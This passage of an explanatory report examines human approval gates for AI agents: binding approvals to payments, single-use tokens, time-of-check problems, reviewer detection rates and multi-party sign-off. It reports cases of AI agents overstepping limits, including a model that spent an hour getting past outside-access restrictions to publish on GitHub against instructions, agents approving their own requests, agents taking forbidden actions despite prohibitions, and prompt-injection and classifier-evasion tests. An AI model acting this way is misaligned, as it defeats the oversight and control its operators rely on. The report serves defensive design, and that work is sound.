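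Most importantly, the next stage has to resemble the previous one. A record of €200 payments is weak evidence of how an agent will handle €50,000 payments, which attract more determined fraudsters. An agent that has only drafted payments has had no opportunity to misuse `pay`. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one with goals contrary to its user's, could exploit an inattentive user to gain more autonomy. Such an agent might have a clean record because it was waiting for a better opportunity.

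OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a version of this problem. The company had given staff limited, monitored access to an internal model that could work on its own for long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, while the benchmark's instructions called for publication on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After about an hour of attempts, the model got past the restrictions on outside access and published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step, which had made the restrictions look more reliable than they were.

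OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

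OpenAI restored limited access under continued monitoring, and in July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't say how many sessions the record covers, and it can include only failures that the monitor or the users noticed. OpenAI says that tests will never perfectly match real use, and that a company therefore needs to be able to pause or roll back a deployment.

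In August, OpenAI applied the same approach to individual jobs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how the company reduced standing privileges, restored code execution in a more limited form, and assessed each job before letting it resume. A significant number of jobs remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments.

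## What an approval must fix before the next step runs

A company that lets its accounts-payable agent call `pay` may still want a person to approve each payment. The payment rule then depends on the event `approved(p, a)`, and the company has to decide what counts as an approval. If a staff member types "yes" in a chat with the agent, the gate can't determine which payment the answer covers or who typed it.

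A reviewer first sees a request and makes a decision. Software then records the decision, and the gate compares the record with the payment just before the payment runs. For the €4,800 invoice, the record might look like this:

```
action         pay €4,800 to account N for invoice 1093
display        the same details, generated by the gate
requested by   accounts-payable agent, session 88
approved by    M. Keller, signed on her phone
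valid          09:00 to 09:30, for one payment
depends on     supplier register entry, version 17
```

Each line is there because of a way in which the payment could otherwise go wrong.

### The payee, the amount and everything else

If the record contained only the session number and the word "approved", the agent could get approval to pay account N and then pay account X. European rules for online payments address the same problem. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code they enter is valid only for that combination.

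Other tools have more arguments that matter. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds an outsider as a hidden recipient. An approval that covered only the main recipient would permit both versions, so an approval should cover every argument. Their system, ASU, writes the whole call in a standard format and computes a digest, a short string that in practice changes if any part of the call changes. The reviewer approves that digest, and if the agent later submits a call with a different one, ASU blocks it.

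ASU also saves the proposed call and runs the saved copy after approval, as does the design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), so the agent cannot change the arguments. Common development tools are often less strict. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten packages for building agents and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the approved arguments fixed, and a fourth did unless somebody could write to its database. The other four allowed the arguments to change after approval. Two of these, LangGraph and Agno, ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when the agent resumed. The audit covers the mechanisms as supplied, and a developer could add the missing checks.

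The reviewer also has to see the call that will run. In the email example, the agent's description omitted the hidden copy, while a description generated from the call listed both recipients. Kodathala and colleagues also tested the form for user confirmations in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical confirmation requests, because the protocol passes on whatever message the tool's server writes. A reviewer can catch a detail only if it is displayed, and even then may not read it.

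### One approval, one payment

The SINCE formula allows one payment per approval. A gate can do much the same by issuing a token for each approval and refusing it after its first use, but this doesn't always prevent a second payment. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, describe a user who confirms a $500 transfer. The bank makes the transfer, but its acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent asks again and the system issues a new token for the same confirmation. The payee receives $1,000, even though each token works only once.

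Agents often propose an equivalent call again when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Xu and colleagues ran agents from three model families through 10,152 trials of this kind, and the agents proposed a repeat in 39.8 per cent of them. The rate was 58.0 per cent after a lost acknowledgement and 24.0 per cent after a restart or a handover to another agent. Repeats would be rarer in ordinary work, where most calls return a clear result.

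A test that only replays old tokens can miss this problem. *APEX* (2026) reports that a payment system for agents blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a spent token, but those attempts don't show what would happen if the agent obtained a new token.

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, keeps one lasting record for each combination of an action and a user's confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record and no new permission. The record moves through three states:

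1. **Issued:** the user has confirmed the payment, and no process has started it.
2. **Prepared:** one process has claimed the payment and created a key to send to the bank with it. No other process can claim it.
3. **Committed:** the bank has returned a receipt with the same key.

If the receipt doesn't arrive, CapLease retries with the same key. A bank that supports such keys recognises the repeat and returns the original result without paying again. But duplicates occurred when Xu and colleagues used a receiving system that ignored the keys. *Agenra* (2026) describes a more cautious design, which uses up the approval before the call runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, so staff have to approve any retry.

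CapLease can also handle two genuine invoices for the same amount, because staff confirm each one separately. But it must detect when two differently written calls request the same payment. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, converting each tool's arguments to a standard form cut the share that escaped detection from 13.9 to 0.9 per cent. An ordinary server database with the same records prevented duplicates just as well, so a company could get this protection without a new kind of token.

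### A time limit on the request and the answer

If an agent delays using an approval, the reasons for it may no longer hold. Tsipursky argues in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock* that a permission for one narrow action that lasts five minutes is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon. His main example also shows that a time limit can't replace binding the approval to the details of the action. An employee approves an order for machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. A five-minute approval would still be valid, so the system has to detect that the order has changed.

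An approval request also needs a limit on how long it stays open. Suppose the agent requests approval at noon, the finance manager stops the agent at 12:30, and a reviewer then clicks "Allow" on the request still on the screen. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that such a late click can run the step, and recommends withdrawing all open requests when somebody stops the agent. In a test in *Stop Means Stop* (2026), the control software rejected a held action after half a second without a decision, and a valid approval that arrived later could not reverse the rejection.

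### Proof that the agent didn't approve itself

An approval proves little if the agent can record it without asking anyone, as it could in the Agent-C experiments. The same is true wherever an agent can press the approve button itself. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner, answered both times.

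Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* recommends that approval of a risky action require something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey. A passkey is a secret key on a person's device, and the device uses it to sign a message after the person unlocks the device. In ASU, the reviewer's phone signs a message tied to the digest of the payment, and the gate verifies the signature with a matching public key. Requiring a passkey adds nothing if the agent controls the computer that holds the key.

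A signature also lets an auditor confirm later whose device approved which payment. Kodathala and colleagues judge that none of the ten packages they audited produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify. Tsipursky wants the record to also name the agent, the limits of its authority and the version of the transaction displayed. However, the phone doesn't show the payment behind the digest, so the reviewer still depends on the approval page to show it accurately. An attacker who controlled that page could display one payment while the phone signed another.

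### When the facts change after approval

Even an approval that covers every argument can be out of date when the agent uses it. Suppose staff approve a payment of €4,800 to a supplier's account N at 9:00, and at 9:20 the supplier closes that account and the finance office updates the register. A payment to N at 9:30 would match the approval exactly but go to the closed account. If the approval named the supplier instead of the account, the payment would go to the new account, but it would also go to a fraudster's account if the fraudster had edited the register.

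Software that checks a fact at one moment and relies on it later may act on a fact that has since changed, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. An agent's authority can change in the same way. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start of several days of negotiations, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

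In the *Agent-First Tool API* design, an agent can do other work while its request awaits approval. One pending payment therefore doesn't hold up the whole session, but the agent's later steps might change the facts the reviewer relied on.

The gate should therefore check again just before the call runs. Biometric Update describes an employee's request for access to a customer dashboard. After approval, the software that grants access reads the details from the approval record, not from the agent. It then checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. If the employee no longer works with that customer, the process pauses for review.

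In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify a similar check for each single-use permission, which can be issued, consumed, expired or revoked. In each of 100 trials on their prototype, 32 processes tried to use one permission at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. The researchers, who work for a security company, say the results don't show that the system is ready for production.

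A second check shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the register could still change in the milliseconds before the payment. To close the gap, one system has to perform the check and the action as a single operation. For example, a payment database could lock the supplier's entry, pay only if it is still version 17, and then release the lock. This is feasible for records inside the company, but the company usually can't lock its own register and the bank's systems together.

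In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark of 66 tasks to study this flaw in agents. They reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12 to 8 per cent by rewriting prompts, monitoring data for changes and combining separate tools into one. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only one other paper on the flaw, which found it in ten open-source browser agents. It arises there because a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

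### Jing's test of the whole chain

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests several of these safeguards on an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. A planner proposes an action, a gate decides on it, an executor runs it and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval covers the exact bytes of the file that will run and can be used only once.

The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden command, 31 attacks on approvals, and 32 technical faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight variants of the system. The main measure, effective attack success, is the share of disguised commands that a variant permitted, leaving out 5 commands that could never have run. The five variants that Jing tested on all 117 remaining commands and reported in the main results were as follows:

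| Variant | Effective attack success |
|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% |
| Full architecture, with a check of the file's bytes before it runs | 30.8% |
| The same, with a sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on what a program can change. Adding one cut successful attacks from 36 to 9. Jing warns against crediting the architecture with this improvement, since the sandbox is part of the environment the agent runs in.

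The table also gives little evidence on approvals, because the gate could allow a command, refuse it or ask a person, and Jing counted "ask" as permission, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent would approve its own request. The evidence comes mainly from 31 attacks on approvals. An early version of the gate tied each approval to a description of the action, so an agent could get a file approved, replace it and run the replacement. Checking the file's bytes before execution raised the number of these attacks blocked from 19 to 28 of 31 (61.3 to 90.3 per cent). In a separate test that ran the files, two of seven altered versions deleted a decoy file before the fix, and none ran afterwards.

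Another early version let agents reuse approvals and blocked only 77.8 per cent of replay attempts. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100 per cent. Jing's design reviews had missed both this fault and the earlier one. The reusable approval had appeared in the results as an ordinary pass until a test replayed it.

The system refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks, a false denial rate of 11.1 per cent, though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 22 per cent. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed changes in fewer folders than the gate did. A company could avoid some of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of allowed folders.

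Jing also found that the log lost 9.66 per cent of records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32 per cent when eight did. If the record marking an approval as used were lost, the agent might be able to use that approval again. A lock on the log stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, who designed both the system and the benchmark and ran everything on a single computer. Jing fixed the cases before testing any variant, which left less room to choose favourable ones. The sandbox result is the least certain, because the 7.7 per cent comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing later ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result (7.6 per cent) had an effect. The two rates are almost equal, but the model had not predicted that any of those 5 commands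 would succeed. One deleted a file on another drive, which the model's assumptions ruled out. A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox helps, since turning it off let 45 of 88 commands run that it had refused.

### Telling the model to ask first

Jing gave Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra an instruction like "get approval before any dangerous action", which would take much less work to write than a gate would take to build. Each model judged 150 of the benchmark's cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 readable answers) and 94.7 per cent of the disguised commands.

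These figures probably make the models look worse than they would be with a real approver, because "ask" again counted as permission, even when a model had been told to ask for approval. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on dangerous operations because it never refused one, but 32.7 per cent of its answers across all the cases were requests for approval. The 78.1 per cent figure applies to an agent whose requests nobody else answers.

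The models' inconsistency is a problem even with a real approver. When asked about the same case five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, even at the setting that should make answers least random. An accounts office could not predict from one test whether the agent would ask before the next payment.

In another experiment, reported in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), agents chose a forbidden action in 12.9 per cent of trials even though their prompts explicitly prohibited it. One scenario, about deleting backups, accounted for most of these cases, and the rate in the other four was 4.6 per cent. The study didn't run the same scenario with and without the prohibition, so it can't show how much the instruction helped. A rate of 4.6 per cent, or about one trial in 22, would still be far too high for payments.

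### Standards that carry an approval

A company can use an existing format for approvals. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one application act on a user's account with another without learning the password. Its traditional permissions are broad, such as reading the user's profile. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field in which an application can request one specific action. Its example is a transfer of 45 euros to Merchant A.

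A second standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), lets the agent's software ask the company's login service to contact the approver directly, usually on another device, so the answer doesn't pass through the agent's chat. IBM describes a system built with Auth0 and Yubico in which the approver might see "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" and, for high-risk actions, has to tap a physical security key. IBM's description promotes the product and includes no test results.

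These standards can carry the details of a payment, but the company still has to decide which payments need approval and who can approve them. As Biometric Update points out, the system that makes the payment has to enforce those details. It also has to keep its own record of used approvals, because an OAuth access token can normally be used repeatedly until it expires.

The standard for rich requests also gives applications no way to find out which details a service expects. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one, along with a standard error for requests with too little detail. The proposal is still a draft, so a company that pays through two banks may need a separate arrangement with each.

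An approval screen can mislead the person approving a payment even if the payment data is sound. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a payment to the merchant's identifier, and its checks rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to change the payee or the amount. But its sample approval screen shows a name that the merchant chooses, so two different merchants can look the same to that person.

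### Time to cancel

A reviewer may approve an invoice and realise ten minutes later that it was fraudulent. Stopping the agent may not help by then. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that interrupting the model, its tools or its server does not reverse payments the agent has already made.

A clearance period holds an approved action for a set time so that somebody can still cancel it. Reid and colleagues recommend them for deals between different companies' agents, which could otherwise conclude a deal before anyone can intervene. They also suggest compulsory delays in markets where many agents react to the same prices, to slow chain reactions.

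Suppose that one approved payment in a thousand is wrong, and that staff would notice half of these within two hours. Holding a €4,800 payment for two hours would then save an average of €2.40 (4,800 × 0.001 × 0.5), but only if someone checks the held payments. That saving could justify the delay for an invoice due next month, but probably not for a payment that a supplier needs before releasing urgent goods.

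The clearance period also gives the facts more time to change, so the gate should repeat its checks when the period ends. The approval's time limit also has to fit with the clearance period. If approvals expire after 30 minutes and payments wait two hours, every payment will fail. The company can avoid this by marking the approval as used when the payment enters the queue and giving the queue a separate deadline.

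Finally, cancelling has to stop the payment itself. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a test in which a user interrupted a 30-second command. The software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect. A cancellation can also arrive just as the payment starts. CapLease records both events in one ledger, so the payment can't start if the cancellation comes first. If the payment comes first, it continues, and the screen should show staff that the money has gone so that they can call the bank at once.

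## Whether reviewers catch the harmful step

A signed record can prove that M. Keller approved a payment of €4,800 to account N at nine o'clock, but not that she compared the account with the supplier register or would have refused if the two had differed. To find out how much protection her approvals give, the company needs her detection rate, the share of harmful requests she refuses.

### What a high approval rate means

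Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. It didn't say how it measured either figure, so the rise could reflect less careful users, better-behaved models or a change in which requests reach a person.

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many users click without reading. But it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user should approve. Suppose staff in the accounts office receive 1,000 payment requests, of which 10 are wrong, and compare two reviewers who each refuse 30:

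| Reviewer | Wrong payments refused | Good payments refused | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% | 3% |

A reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99 per cent, more than either of them. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for measuring detection unless somebody also knows which requests were harmful, and the easiest way to know that is to plant some harmful requests.

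### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the answer was. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode. Its published totals imply the following breakdown:

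| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, 943 would have been stopped, only 6 more than with the classifier alone. The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

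The classifier is a separate Claude model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and tool results, which may contain planted instructions. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reasons about what the first flagged.

The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to be chance, but there are reasons to doubt it would be the same in an office. The testers had no code or money of their own at risk. Anthropic chose the commands, built the classifier, and published the result in the post announcing that automatic mode would become the default on several plans from 14 August. The post omits how many harmless commands either side refused and whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If its position wasn't random, some of the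 fall from 17 to 5 per cent could have arisen because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

The classifier did somewhat worse on harder cases. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier also blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 tool calls from ordinary work by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic says the classifier doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The test with planted commands compared it with typical review, which is a lower standard.

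Evidence from real sessions points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and another model graded the harm.

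Two outside organisations tested automatic mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each of three Claude models in automatic mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded without the safeguard, so the test shows much more about the models than about the classifier. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, cites a stress test by Ji and colleagues in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. None of these tests compared people with the classifier on the same commands, so the 13.6 per cent figure still rests on Anthropic's study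 alone.

### Whether fewer prompts bring more attention

Designers of security warnings and phone permissions faced habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, long before AI agents. In her review of that work, Yan distinguishes habituation from overlooking or misunderstanding a permission, which can happen even when people aren't tired of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that phone permissions cover access to protected resources, whereas a coding agent chooses its commands as it works. It found no earlier study of how developers decide on a coding agent's requests as they arrive.

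Yan's experiment suggests that cutting the number of prompts may not be enough. She had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Some participants were asked to approve every action, some saw only the 10 actions that a model had escalated (including all 7 cases of overreach), and some wrote rules in advance for which actions the agent could take, had to ask about or could never take.

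| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant, on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model first, then participant | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Participant's own rules, then participant | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Participants who saw 10 prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 for those who saw 18, but they blocked no more overreach. A day of 18 actions is probably too short for fatigue to matter much, so the result doesn't contradict the fall Anthropic reported after 50 prompts. It suggests that people also approve unwanted actions for reasons other than fatigue.

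The participants who wrote rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group. Yan can't explain why they approved more, and the comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which actions they saw. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company can't judge its reviewers by asking whether they feel in control.

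People in Yan's study blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. Over a third of the actions in her study were overreach, while Anthropic hid one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Her prompts also described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount. Some of the overreach was harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people asked to approve every action allowed. Excluding that call, this group blocked 68 per cent of the overreach.

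The wording of a prompt limits what even an attentive person can catch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. These counts can't show how often review works, since a prompt that prevents damage is unlikely to produce a report. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on one line. In the accounts office, such a prompt would show only `pay(X, 4800)`. A better one would add that X differs from the account on file.

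### Approving a plan or approving each step

Some agents present a plan and ask the user to approve all of it at once. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single requests. Anthropic interprets this as closer scrutiny, which may be right, but users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is easy to change before the work has started. The figures don't show how many of the rejected plans would have done harm.

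*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of review with 248 people and six simulated errands. Participants could edit the agent's plan, check each action as it came up, do both, or do neither. Three of the six plans contained flaws. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, only 3 to 21 per cent distrusted a flawed one, depending on the errand and the group. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date. But people may still have trouble spotting flaws in plausible plans, since a better model's mistakes could be even harder to see.

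Two of the errands show which errors each kind of review can reveal. In one, the user wanted two currency exchanges. The plan put both into a single step, but the software ran only one action per step, so the second exchange never happened. Nobody without access to the plan completed this errand, even when they could check every action, because the missing exchange never came up for checking. Only 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit the plan got it right. In the other errand, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The trip was correct in 3 to 6 per cent of cases without step-by-step checks and 22 to 23 per cent with them.

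Participants' edits also made the three correct plans slightly worse on average. In a task about setting alarms, the success rate fell from 95 to 75 per cent when people could edit the plan and the agent then ran it automatically. An accounts office can avoid this by letting reviewers approve or refuse a payment but not rewrite it.

The accounts-payable agent's plan might read "open the inbox, look up each supplier, pay the account on file". A reviewer could notice if the look-up were missing, but couldn't check any account or amount, because the agent hasn't read the invoices yet. A prompt for `pay(N, 4800)` shows the account and amount, but not whether the agent looked up the supplier. The gate can check the order of the steps by itself, so the company can have the reviewer concentrate on the invoice and the account.

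Plans also change. Suppose Keller approves a plan to pay three invoices, and a fourth arrives while the agent is working. If her approval covers "today's invoices", the agent may pay one she has never seen. If any change cancels her approval, even an extra look-up will interrupt her. A sensible compromise would let the agent repeat harmless look-ups but require new approval to add a payment, change a payee or amount, or remove a verification step. The new prompt should show only what has changed, because a reviewer who gets the whole plan again may assume she has already approved it. The plan can also include an exception from the start, such as "if the account differs from the register, stop and ask".

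Broad consent is hard even for software to interpret. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had already agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A classifier given the instruction "deal with today's invoices" could make the same mistake about the fourth payment.

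### When a checkpoint is worth its cost

A company can decide where to ask for approval by comparing what a review is likely to save with what it costs. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *L* the loss if it goes through, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of the review. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

With a perfect reviewer, a €5 check on a €4,800 payment pays for itself if more than about one payment in a thousand is wrong. With a less reliable reviewer, more of the payments have to be wrong. Anthropic's detection rates come from testers reading commands, not from accountants reading invoices, but they show how much *d* matters:

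| Detection rate | The check pays if more than this share of payments is wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 960 |
| 17% | 1 in 163 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 131 |
| 5% | 1 in 48 |

This treats each review as independent, although every prompt may reduce the reviewer's attention to the next. Suppose the office handles 100 invoices a day. Ten, for €4,800 each, have new bank details, and 1 in 100 of these is fraudulent. The other ninety are for €200 each to accounts on file, and 1 in 5,000 of these is wrong. The expected loss per day is €480 on the ten risky invoices and €3.60 on the ninety routine ones. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 17 per cent of the wrong payments among the first 50 prompts of the day and 5 per cent after that, and that the risky invoices arrive evenly through the day.

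| | Review all 100 | Review only the risky 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection rate | 11% | 17% |
| Expected loss prevented per day | €53.20 | €81.60 |
| Cost of review per day | €500 | €50 |

Reviewing every invoice costs ten times as much and prevents less loss, so it would be the worse choice even if the reviewer's time were free. The ninety extra prompts prevent about €0.40 of losses on routine invoices but add €28.80 of losses on risky ones. The cost of a checkpoint therefore has to include its effect on the other checkpoints. If the company must review everything, for example because its auditors insist, it can limit the added losses by putting the risky invoices first.

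Improving *d* may be worth more than changing the number of prompts. If a clear warning about the changed account raised detection on the risky invoices to 50 per cent, the same ten reviews would prevent €240 a day in losses.

Refusing good payments also costs money. If the reviewer wrongly refuses one good invoice in 50, and each refusal leads to a €20 late fee, that adds an average of 40 cents to the cost of each review. The chance of harm can also change once people know the rule. If the office reviews only payments above €1,000, a fraudster will send an invoice for €950. The office should therefore also check a random sample of smaller payments.

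The detection rate is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate, and an office can't infer it from its approval log. To measure it, the office could plant false invoices, as Anthropic planted commands, and have the gate block those payments even if the reviewer approves them. If the reviewer caught 3 out of 20, the estimate would be 15 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 36 per cent. That would be enough to show that the review isn't working well, but the range would be too wide to show whether a new approval screen had made it slightly better.

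### Proportionate checks in Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, supports this selective approach in the AI risk guidelines it issued for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, institutions should match their controls, including human oversight, to their exposure to risk. They have to meet the expectations in two phases, by October 2027 and October 2028. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that assessments should consider the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the system has. Basic policies are enough for proofreading emails, but decisions about credit or insurance need stricter controls.

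The guidelines cover AI in general, and MAS plans to consult on further guidance for agents in 2027. For individual actions, a more specific model is SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), which MAS published with banks and technology companies in July. As Fintech News Singapore describes it, SAFR puts a check between the agent and the financial system, with four possible outcomes. The accounts office might use them like this:

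| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Run automatically | €200 to an account that the supplier has used for years |
| Run and flag for monitoring | €350 to the same account, when the usual invoice is €200 |
| Send to a person | €4,800 to an account that entered the register yesterday |
| Reject | Any payment to an account that isn't in the register |

Flagging takes none of the reviewer's time before the payment, but it helps only if somebody reads the flags while the bank can still recover the money. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so a bank can't assume that following SAFR meets the guidelines.

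In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times), Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable costs, and running the model made up 20 to 25 per cent. Pan wants banks to collect evidence on which reviews catch serious problems and which only add delay. He accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. Keller's signature on every large payment could be worth keeping for that reason, but the bank shouldn't count it as protection against fraud until it has tested how often she catches a false invoice.

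## Requiring more than one party to sign off

If Keller catches too few false invoices, the accounts office can require a colleague to approve each invoice as well. He may notice something she missed, and he makes it harder for her to pay a fake invoice of her own, because she would need his help. A two-key lock like Saltzer and Schroeder's protects against a dishonest key holder even if neither holder examines anything. To catch mistakes, however, both people have to check the payment, and each has to notice some mistakes that the other misses.

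### Ways to divide a decision

The simplest design prevents whoever proposes a payment from approving it. Having an agent propose and a person approve doesn't guarantee this separation. If Keller tells the agent to pay an invoice and then approves its request, she has both proposed and approved the payment. The gate therefore has to record who gave the agent its task, as well as which agent made the call.

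Under dual control, two people act together. For example, the gate might release a payment only if two phones sign it within a minute of each other. A thief with one stolen phone couldn't pay anyone, but the two employees would have to be free at the same time.

A quorum requires *m* of *n* named approvers to agree at any time before the request expires. With a quorum of two, the payment rule becomes:

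`pay(i) → ONCE approved(i, u) AND ONCE approved(i, v)`

Here *i* is one payment, with its payee, amount and invoice number, and *u* and *v* are two different people, neither of whom proposed the payment. If the rule didn't require different people, Keller could satisfy it by clicking "approve" twice.

A company can also ask people in different roles to approve in turn. A warehouse manager might confirm that the goods arrived before a treasurer confirms the supplier's bank account. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, divided a purchase into authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and, only after those three steps, authorising the payment. If a different person does each step, they argued, the books should match what happened unless some of those people conspire. They also suggested choosing the people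 at random, so that nobody can count on working with an accomplice.

### Fixed roles and earlier steps

The office can separate these duties by role, so that clerks propose payments, managers approve them and nobody holds both roles. Or it can let Keller do either job, but never both for the same invoice. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, call a fixed division of roles static separation of duty. They call it dynamic when the division depends on what people do.

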